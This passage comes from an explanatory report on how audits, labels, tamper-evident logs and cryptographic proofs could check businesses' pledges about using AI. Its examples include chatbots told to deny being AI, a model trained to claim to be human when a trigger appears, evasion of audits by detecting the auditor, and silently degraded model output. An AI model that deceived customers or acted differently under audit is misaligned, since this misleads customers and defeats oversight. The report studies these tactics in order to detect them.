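| Supplier contracts and invoices | Look for AI avatar or image services, and for terms on which AI tools a designer may use | Have an agency buy the AI service and bill for "design" |
| Image files | Ask for the camera originals and the other frames from the shoot | Photograph a screen that shows a synthetic model |
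| Marketing payments and customer refunds | Match refunds to five-star reviews, and ask what each agency did for its fee | Pay reviewers from the owner's private account |

The auditor should choose the items to examine, starting from what customers saw. If Aerie supplied a list of 300 photo shoots, every shoot on it might be real. If the auditor instead picked 300 pictures from the website and the brand's paid social-media posts, Aerie couldn't steer the check away from a synthetic model. Starting from invoices catches different things. An invoice from a company that makes AI avatars should correspond to a picture or film, and Aerie would have to identify it.

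Conversation logs let an auditor see what real customers were told, which outside testers can't. If one customer in 50 asks whether the chatbot is human, a shop with a million logged conversations has about 20,000 that include the question. An auditor could grade 300 of those at random. If all 300 customers got an honest answer, the rate of false answers is probably below 1%. The shop could not have recognised these conversations as tests, because they took place before the auditor picked them. A search for the words "human" or "robot" would miss customers who asked in some other way, so the auditor should also read a random sample of all the conversations.

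The auditor also has to check whether the records are complete. A shop that rents its model pays the developer according to how much text the model handles. If the logs contain a million conversations and the invoices cover enough text for 1.3 million, the shop has to explain the other 300,000. Staff may have been testing the chatbot, or somebody may have deleted conversations from the logs. Tamper-proof logs would make deletion easier to detect.

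A similar comparison can expose a false system prompt. The auditor takes customers' questions from the logs and puts them to the same model, using the prompt the shop handed over. If Emma dodged the question of whether she was an AI in half of the logged conversations but admits it in every replay, the shop was probably using a different prompt. But the developer may have changed the model since then, so the auditor would need to know which version the shop was renting when the conversations were logged.

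### How much access is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main levels of access:

- With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and look at the outputs.
- With grey-box access, they also get limited information about the inside of the system, such as how likely the model thought each possible next word was.
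- With white-box access, they can examine the whole model, including its weights, and can retrain it to see what it is capable of.
- With outside-the-box access, they get information about how people built the system and use it. This includes code, documents, training data, details of deployment and the results of the company's own tests.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits have several weaknesses. Nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual message triggers. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. A tester who reads "I'm Emma from the support team" can't tell whether the model wrote that or a filter replaced the model's honest answer. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

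*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives auditors concrete evidence about the particular system, works however the system is built, and lets auditors easily repeat their queries. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a minimum may not be enough. But the paper's claim that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice is too strong, because a shop whose software recognises the auditor's account can switch to an honest prompt during the test.

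White-box access would add little to an audit of most shops. A shop that rents its chatbot has no weights to show, and if it has told the chatbot to lie, the instruction is usually in the system prompt. The auditor needs outside-the-box access to see that prompt, along with the logs, contracts and payments. The main exception is a shop that has retrained an open-weight model. It could have trained the model to claim to be human only when a message contains a genuine order number, without mentioning this in the prompt. An auditor would then want the weights and the training data.

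Companies often resist giving auditors deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe safeguards such as letting auditors analyze a system without being able to copy it, having them work in a secure room, and binding them by contract. A shop could use the same safeguards to protect its chat logs, which contain customers' addresses, order histories and sometimes medical details.

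Casper and colleagues also conclude that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had. A company could write "An independent auditor found no deception" on its website whether the auditor asked the chatbot 30 questions or read every system prompt since January, but customers should trust the second audit much more.

### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor with full access can still ignore problems, and has a reason to if the company can hire a more lenient auditor next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing that incentive would change what auditors reported.

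In Gujarat, a state in western India, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years. About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
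2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant couldn't withhold payment for an unwelcome result.
3. They sent other technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). According to the repeat measurements, the true figure was 59%. Even if every plant that failed was over the limit, so were 52 of every 93 plants that passed, which is more than half.

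Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the biggest polluters made most of the cuts. This moderate fall came without any change to the pollution limits or the fines. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. The researchers made all the changes together, so we can't tell how much each would have achieved alone.

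The conflict of interest would be much the same for a brand that hired an auditor to check its pledge. In Lizzeri's model, competition among certifiers can lead to fuller disclosure, but the model doesn't address this problem because Lizzeri assumes that certifiers truthfully report whatever they choose to reveal. In Gujarat, auditors competed for clients and misreported the results.

Repeat checks should be easier for some parts of a pledge than they were for pollution. A plant's emissions vary daily, so two honest measurements can differ. A camera file or a customer's payment stays the same, so a second auditor who examines the same 30 pictures should reach the same answer about nearly all of them. Chatbots are harder to recheck because the shop may have changed the system prompt since the first audit. The first auditor would have to keep a copy of the prompt and the transcripts for the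 second one.

Two other conditions in Gujarat may not carry over. The plants had to be audited, whereas a brand that dislikes its randomly assigned auditor can leave a voluntary scheme or join a more lenient one. The plants' results also went to a regulator with the power to punish them. A truthful report that a brand had used synthetic models would have less effect if it went only to the brand itself.

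### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to compare results by race and sex. The employer must publish the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices to applicants. In the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

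It's impossible to tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own use of a tool meets that test. Two employers could use the same software and correctly reach different answers, because their managers may give its score different weight, which applicants can't see. An employer with no audit on its website may have broken the law, decided that the law didn't apply, or never used such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that complied but not the ones that failed to.

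The published audits were also hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported an impact ratio above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. If a tool advances 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Employers with worse ratios had a reason not to publish, because the results might help somebody sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculated that the maximum penalty for a year without an audit was $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

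A pledge would have the same weakness if the company decided which of its systems and pictures the audit covered. A shop could leave out its phone chatbot by calling it a "call-routing tool". New York City also had no central collection of audit reports, so the students had to search each employer's site. A public register of every employer using such software, including those that considered themselves exempt, would have let the students see who was claiming an exemption.

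The city didn't make up for this with enforcement. Its consumer agency relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none by the time of their study. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller criticised how the agency handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

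The comptroller's count shows how much two reviewers can differ, which is a good reason to have a second reviewer. It doesn't show that most of the 32 companies broke the law, because the comptroller counted potential violations.

### What a reviewer may see and what it may publish

Wright and colleagues could see only what employers chose to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how unpublished material can change an outsider's judgment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models for this review, working from the internal version.

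METR's access was still narrow, because it worked only from the report and depended on Anthropic's staff having written down what mattered. Anthropic could also redact METR's review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. Because METR disclosed the veto, readers could consider whether Anthropic had removed anything.

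METR got more access for a later assessment, but readers could see less of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

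A shop's auditor could adopt those terms. If the shop removed something from the report, the auditor could disclose that and say whether the conclusion depended on it. Shops also have a weaker case for secrecy than the developer of an advanced model. Customers' names should stay private, but a rival would gain little from learning that a shop's chatbot is told to call itself Emma and deny being AI.

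### Badges for human-made work

Most customers will see only a label, not an audit report. In March 2026, BBC News counted at least eight initiatives offering labels such as "Proudly Human" and "No AI Was Used", according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026). The Verge later counted twelve. Amna Khan, a consumer expert at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that competing definitions of "human-made" were confusing consumers.

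Four of the schemes show how much the labels differ. The loosest, human-made.it, invites people who have made something to download a badge and display it. The evidence is the maker's word. Visitors can report suspected AI use through a form, so the scheme relies on them to recognize it, which most people are bad at.

Not By AI, which offers badges for websites, books, films and other work, has a more precise definition. Willison (2023) quotes its rule for text at the time, which required "less than 10% of AI output". That lets a writer take a few phrases from a chatbot, but it is a poor fit for a pledge about deception, because a 1,000-word product page could include a 90-word AI-written testimonial from an invented customer and still qualify. The definition also doesn't settle how to count a paragraph that a person wrote and AI then polished. *Race on to establish globally recognised AI-free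 logo* lists Not By AI among three labels that anyone can download, free or for a fee, with little or no auditing.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark in early 2025. An author or publisher registers a book in a public database, which shows whether a human wrote the text (Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025)). The author or publisher still supplies the evidence, but a reader can look up a book to see whether the badge on its cover is genuine, and an author who lies has made a specific false statement under their own name. The mark covers only the text, so a reader can't use it to check whether AI made the cover picture.

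A fourth scheme, aifreecert, charges for certification and uses professional analysts and AI-detection software to examine the work. It is the only one of the four in which someone other than the maker checks for AI before awarding the badge. Analysts who receive only the finished text face the same problem as anyone who uses a detector on a review. Drafts, notes and layered image files would give them more evidence.

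The descriptions of all four focus on how a maker gets a badge, not on what happens a year later. That may not matter much for a novel, because the text stays the same after publication. A shop's chatbot can change overnight, so anyone issuing a badge for it would need to set an expiry date, repeat the checks and be able to cancel the badge. If the badge were only an image file, a shop could keep displaying it after a complaint, and the label's owner might have to go to court to stop it. A badge that linked to a live entry in a public register would be easier to withdraw, because the owner could change the entry.

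Organic food is a credence good too, but "organic" has regulations and agencies that enforce them, as a consumer expert points out in The Verge's article on human-made labels, *Really, you made this without AI?* No agency decides what "human-made" means. A false label could still break Section 5 of the FTC Act, though a vague definition would make that harder to prove.

### TRUSTe's privacy seal

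Certification can go wrong even when the certifier has a written standard and promises repeat checks, as happened with an earlier seal from TRUSTe. From the late 1990s, TRUSTe let paying websites display its seal if they met its requirements for handling personal data.

Benjamin Edelman, an economist, compared certified and uncertified sites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011). Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. He argued that it arose because TRUSTe did little to verify applicants and untrustworthy sites had more to gain from looking respectable. Sites certified by BBBOnLine, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

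Edelman's data measured how safe websites were, including whether they sent spam or spread unwanted software, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. A site could follow its privacy policy and still be unsafe. But customers who saw the seal probably took it as a general sign of trustworthiness, when on average sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. A lax "no fake reviews" badge could similarly attract shops with invented reviews, because they need to reassure customers more than shops that customers already trust.

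TRUSTe had promised to recertify every company each year, but the FTC (2015) alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to report in detail on some of its practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

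TRUSTe replied that it had missed fewer than 10% of the reviews it should have done, all for companies with multi-year contracts (*FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014)). If so, it had more than 10,000 reviews to do and carried out over 90% of them, a better record than one would guess from the headline figure. But the seal looked the same on every site, so a customer couldn't tell whether TRUSTe had checked a particular company that year. Showing the date of the last review beside the seal would have exposed each missed check at almost no cost.

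The two findings point to different faults. Edelman's result suggests that TRUSTe's standard let in too many bad sites, and TRUSTe might not have removed them even if it had done every yearly review to that standard. A shop that wants a credible badge therefore needs a certifier that sometimes refuses applicants and publishes how often it does so.

### Why some audits worked

| Audit or label | Who chose the checker | Who decided what the check covered | Who checked the checker |
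|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Researchers and the regulator | Other technical staff, on a random sample |
| New York City hiring software | The employer | Largely the employer | A city agency, which relied on complaints |
| METR's October review | Anthropic | METR worked from Anthropic's report | Nobody, though METR disclosed its access |
| TRUSTe | The website that wanted the seal | TRUSTe | The FTC, after several years |
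| Self-awarded badge | Nobody checks | The maker | Visitors who complain |

Of the five, only Gujarat's new system both took the choice of auditor away from the company and had someone else repeat part of the work. It is also the only one with experimental evidence that the audits became more truthful and that companies behaved better. METR's review had neither safeguard, but its readers could at least judge how much weight to give its findings, whereas most of the self-awarded badges have no findings.

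A pledge scheme could copy the Gujarat audit experiment without a new law. A trade association could collect fees from its members, assign auditors at random and send a second auditor to re-check one audit in ten. It would also have to publish the names of members that failed or left before an audit. The association may not want to do that because its income comes from those members, so somebody outside the industry should control the list.

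### What an audit would cost a small shop

Large brands could easily afford such an audit, but small shops might not be able to. Suppose an audit costs $3,000. That is trivial for a brand with Aerie's $2 billion in sales, but for a shop with $300,000 in annual sales it is 1% of revenue and possibly a large part of profit. Honest small shops might then go without a badge, and customers might wrongly take its absence as a bad sign.

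Auditing only some shops each year would cut the cost, but it could also remove the deterrent. Suppose fake reviews would earn a shop $5,000, an audit catches 90% of the shops that use them, and a shop loses $20,000 in business if the scheme expels it. With an audit every year, a cheating shop's expected loss is $18,000, so cheating doesn't pay. If auditors visit one shop in ten, the average audit cost falls to $300 per shop, but the expected loss falls to $1,800, and cheating pays. If they visit three in ten, the cost is $900 per shop and the expected loss is $5,400, just enough to deter cheating. This works only if shops don't know in advance which of them will be audited.

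Shops that buy the same chatbot could also share part of the cost of an audit. If 500 shops use it, an auditor could examine its standard system prompt and filters once, for perhaps $20,000, or $40 per shop, and then check only what each shop had changed. Sharing works less well for pictures and reviews, which each shop produces or collects for itself.

Another option is to exempt the smallest businesses. American farms that sell no more than $5,000 worth of organic food a year can call it organic without paying for certification, although they still have to follow the rules. A similar exemption for shops would help the businesses least able to pay for an audit, but it would also leave unaudited the obscure sellers who have little reputation to lose and the most to gain from a false promise.

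## Signed logs and cryptographic proof

An auditor who reads a company's chat logs and system prompts can't tell from the files alone whether someone edited them before the audit. Cryptography can show whether that happened and can be used to check a few other things, but each tool proves only a narrow claim, and none proves that the company doesn't deceive its customers.

### Four tools and what they prove

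A hash commitment proves that a text hasn't changed since a certain date. Signed image records use a hash to fingerprint a picture, and a shop could fingerprint its system prompt the same way. It could publish the fingerprint in March and show the prompt to an auditor in June. If the auditor's software calculates the same fingerprint, the shop already had that text in March. The shop should add a long random number to the prompt before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, a rival could try likely prompts until one matched.

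An append-only log proves that nobody has quietly removed or rewritten an entry. Such logs often arrange their entries' fingerprints in a Merkle tree. Software hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. In a log of a million conversations, 20 fingerprints are enough to connect any one conversation to the root, because 2^20 is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, they make a 640-byte proof. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. *Right to History* (2026), a paper on recording what AI agents do, cites a design that needs only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

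These proofs work only if someone outside the company has kept an earlier root hash of the log. If the company held the only copy, it could rebuild the whole log undetected. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its receipts for AI decisions, which it describes as local evidence rather than a public transparency system.

Hardware attestation proves that a particular program is running. A secure chip fingerprints the program as it loads and signs the result with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. A customer's software can then verify the signature with the chip maker's public key and check whether the fingerprint matches a program the shop has published.

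A zero-knowledge proof can show that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the model. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and the proof shows that the reply was produced with those weights.

### The public log of website certificates

Certificates, which confirm that a key belongs to a particular website, have had public logs for more than a decade. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and made false ones for Google and other sites. The sites' owners had no public list to search for certificates in their names. A system called Certificate Transparency now provides such lists, and according to *Right to History* it protects billions of certificates. In 2015 Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that Symantec, then a leading issuer, had created without permission.

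The system works partly because Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a criminal. A chatbot works with or without a log entry, so a shop that copied the system would need another way to deter unlogged conversations.

### A logging design for "no hidden bots"

The furniture shop that promised its customers "no hidden bots" could combine a commitment, a log and an audit as follows:

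1. The shop publishes a list of the channels it uses to talk to customers, and a fingerprint of each system prompt with its start date.
2. During each conversation, the shop's software records the messages, the time, the channel, the prompt version and whether a person or an AI replied. It adds a random number, fingerprints the whole record and puts the fingerprint in the log. An outside organisation publishes the log's root every hour.
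3. The customer gets a signed receipt with the entry's place in the log and everything needed to recalculate the fingerprint from their own copy of the chat.
4. At the end of the month, an auditor picks 300 entries using random numbers that the shop couldn't have predicted, such as the results of a public lottery.
5. The shop hands over those 300 records. The auditor recalculates their fingerprints, reads the conversations, compares the "human" ones with staffing records and replays the others with the committed prompt.

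The log must include conversations with human staff, because a shop hiding a bot would label it as a person. The auditor should also count any record that the shop can't produce as a failure. Otherwise the shop could withhold the worst ones and claim to have lost them.

The table assumes a million logged conversations and no help from customers unless it mentions them.

| What the shop does | Does the design catch it? |
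|---|---|
| Rewrites its system prompt after a complaint and backdates it | Yes. The new text doesn't match the published fingerprint. |
| Deletes 2% of the records | Almost certainly. The chance that 300 draws include at least one is 99.8%. |
| Lets the chatbot claim to be human in 1% of conversations | Probably. The chance of drawing at least one is 95%. |
| Does the same, but adds a million invented honest conversations | Less often. The chance falls to 78%, unless the auditor also contacts customers or compares the log with the shop's AI bills. |
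| Commits to an honest prompt and uses another | Perhaps, if the replayed answers differ from the logged ones. |
| Labels AI replies as human | Perhaps, if staffing records show that nobody was on duty. |
| Leaves conversations out of the log | Only if a customer looks for the missing entry. |
| Runs a second chatbot on an unlisted channel | No. |

### What never enters the log

Cryptography can show whether log entries have been changed, but not whether the company recorded everything it should have. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, illustrates this gap. Its log links each entry to the one before, so a check detects changes to the entries or their order. But the check also accepts an empty log or one with the end cut off, so a company that recorded nothing would pass.

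Promises about reviews have the same gap, because a reviewer the shop paid in cash would appear in its log as an ordinary customer.

Log entries can also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether a log stays complete and fast when a system is busy. If the furniture shop's log dropped entries on Black Friday, an auditor would struggle to tell whether the server was overloaded or someone had left them out deliberately.

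### Receipts for customers

Customers know which conversations they had, so they can find omissions that an auditor can't. Suppose the shop gives out receipts but leaves 1,000 conversations out of the log, and one customer in 200 looks up their receipt. The chance that at least one customer finds an entry missing is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or more than 99%. If the shop leaves out 100 conversations, the chance is about 39%. Browser software written by someone other than the shop could check every receipt automatically.

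Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This is a good reason not to accept a receipt as proof of which model was running, but it is less of a problem here because the customer compares the receipt with a public log and their own copy of the chat. A signed receipt is strong evidence against the shop if its entry is missing from the log or its fingerprint doesn't match what the customer saw.

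The shop could get round this by giving no receipt in the conversations it wants to hide. Promising a receipt for every conversation on every channel would close much of that loophole. A tester who recorded a chat without a receipt would then have evidence of a breach, and wouldn't need to prove that an AI had written the replies. But customers would notice a missing receipt only if they knew about the promise, and someone talking to an unlisted WhatsApp account might never have heard of it.

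### Attesting to the chatbot

Attestation can prove which system prompt produced a reply, which even a complete log can't do. This works if the company runs its chatbot in a protected part of a computer and the fingerprint the chip produces covers the prompt.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a similar system for safety tests. An auditor's tests run on the model inside a protected computer, which publishes the signed result in a public registry. People who later use the model receive a signed statement with each reply, linking the reply to their question, the model and its test result. Encryption between the user and the protected computer prevents anyone from rewriting the reply in transit. A shop could not replace "I'm an AI" with "I'm Emma from the support team" at that stage, but it could still do so in its own web page or app, after decryption.

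The prototype ran on Amazon's servers with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model with eight billion parameters. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, a 100-word reply of about 130 tokens would take 71 seconds instead of less than one. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, 48 times the $0.12 cost on the GPU. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU, and the protection itself only roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times on GPUs that support attestation.

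Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on several makers' machines so that people can choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test questions.

A chip will sign the fingerprint of any prompt, honest or dishonest, so somebody still has to read the prompt. The developer may also change what the model does without the shop's knowledge. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a policy that Anthropic published in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable. If software detected someone using Fable for certain AI research that its terms forbade, the model's performance would silently get worse, by means that included modifying the prompt. A furniture shop would be unlikely to trigger that rule,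 but its commitment to its own prompt wouldn't cover such a change.

### Detecting a swapped model

A provider can save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. A shop that rents its model through an intermediary may therefore not know which model it is getting. That would make an auditor's replays unreliable.

Asking the chatbot which model it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told three other models in the system prompt that they were LLaMA, which made the models' answers a much less reliable guide to their identity. Software that classified text by its style also did no better than guessing at distinguishing models from their compressed versions.

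Statistical tests have since improved. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) sends 200 requests and counts the replies that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. The requests cost less than 16 cents. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting when a provider swapped the model in 10% of replies. It wrongly flagged honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. But in one setting, it never detected a 10% swap to the previous release of the same model.

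This test is poorly suited to checking a pledge about chatbots. It treats a provider's default system prompt as a legitimate variation, so it is designed to play down a change that could matter a great deal to customers. The auditor also needs the weights of the advertised model, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep private.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses fingerprints of a model's intermediate calculations, which can reveal a change to the prompt or the model. According to Song, such methods work when the checker has the model's weights and full input text. An auditor could have both if the shop used an open-weight model and handed over its prompt.

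### What a proof of the calculation costs

Re-running a large model takes a lot of computation, but checking a calculation can take much less than repeating it. Language models spend much of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*, which takes 75 million. If the checker picks each number in *r* from two billion possibilities, a wrong *C* has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks of this kind, and zero-knowledge systems also hide the numbers.

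Proofs for language models were very slow until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a prototype called FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

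*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one high-end GPU, or about nine seconds of GPU time for a 1,024-token request. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The overhead is still 72 to 94 times the compute needed to run the model normally. Each proof is almost 19 megabytes, so proofs for a million conversations would fill about 19 terabytes.

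*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. At that price, a shop would pay $64,000 to prove a million conversations of that length, but about $19 to prove an auditor's sample of 300. Sable proves the output of its own whole-number version of the model, and in one test that version's first choice of token matched the ordinary model's only 86.3% of the time. The shop would therefore have to serve customers with the whole-number version from the start. Sable is also unsuitable for secret models, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

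A faster method is to commit to the whole calculation and open only randomly chosen parts. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a seven-billion-parameter model, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. The guarantee is weaker, because a small change may lie in a part that nobody opens.

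### What a valid proof can still conceal

All these proofs establish which calculation produced a reply, but the calculation can be correct even if the system prompt tells Emma to deny being an AI. The systems differ in whether the customer could discover that instruction. Sable's checker must receive the model's entire input, including the system prompt. Song's system can keep the prompt hidden and prove only that it matches the one the provider committed to. An auditor would then have to read the prompt once, and after that customers could check that the shop was still using it.

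The details of these systems matter for short answers. Song's default settings allow a provider to replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and Song explicitly excludes small changes made after the model has run. Changing "No" to "Yes" when a customer asks "Are you human?" may alter only one token. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a shorter reply, so a shop could cut "I'm Emma, an AI assistant" to "I'm Emma". Sable's proofs suit a promise about disclosure better because they cover the whole reply and where it ends.

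### What the shop reveals, and the risk to customers

Under the logging design, the public would see the list of channels, the dates of each prompt and the size of the log. Rivals could tell from the log's size how busy the shop's support desk was. The auditor would also see the prompts, the sampled conversations, the staffing records and the name and version of the model. For attestation, the shop would have to publish enough of its program for outsiders to recreate the fingerprint, or let an auditor recreate it. It would never need to reveal a model's weights.

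The greater risk is to customers, whose chats can contain private details. A fingerprint doesn't contain the text, but someone could guess a short message and check whether its fingerprint matches. If a conversation contained only a standard greeting and a five-digit order number, a computer could try all 100,000 possibilities in a fraction of a second. The random number in each record prevents this, provided the shop keeps it secret from everyone except the customer and the auditor. The public log should also leave out exact times, since someone who knew when their partner was chatting to a pharmacy might use the time to identify the record.

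*PerceptFence* reduces the privacy risk by logging decisions without the words on the screen. A shop could log only that its chatbot showed an AI notice, but then an auditor couldn't read what the chatbot told the customer. If the shop logs full conversations, reading only 300 in a million at least limits the intrusion to 0.03% of them.

Customers may also have a right to make the shop delete their data. The shop could erase the conversation and its random number but leave the fingerprint in the log, since the fingerprint alone would reveal practically nothing. A dishonest shop might claim that every customer it lied to had asked for deletion. The auditor would need to see the requests, and should be suspicious if they were much more common among the sampled conversations than among the rest.

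### Who offers such proof now

The projects described here mostly serve people who buy or evaluate AI models, not a shop's customers. According to Constantin, Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". Constantin lists its possible users as evaluators, regulators and customers of services that pass requests between models. Attestable, a startup, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 for zero-knowledge proofs of AI output. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company labels its speed figures as early results from a single GPU.

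Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from Apple devices, is probably the closest thing to a consumer version of this. An iPhone sends a request to a server only after the server attests that it is running software listed in a public log. This protects the privacy of requests but doesn't show whether a chatbot is honest about itself. Apple also makes the phone that does the checking, whereas a furniture shop's customers would mostly see its chatbot through a web page written by the shop. They would need a separate program to check the attestation.
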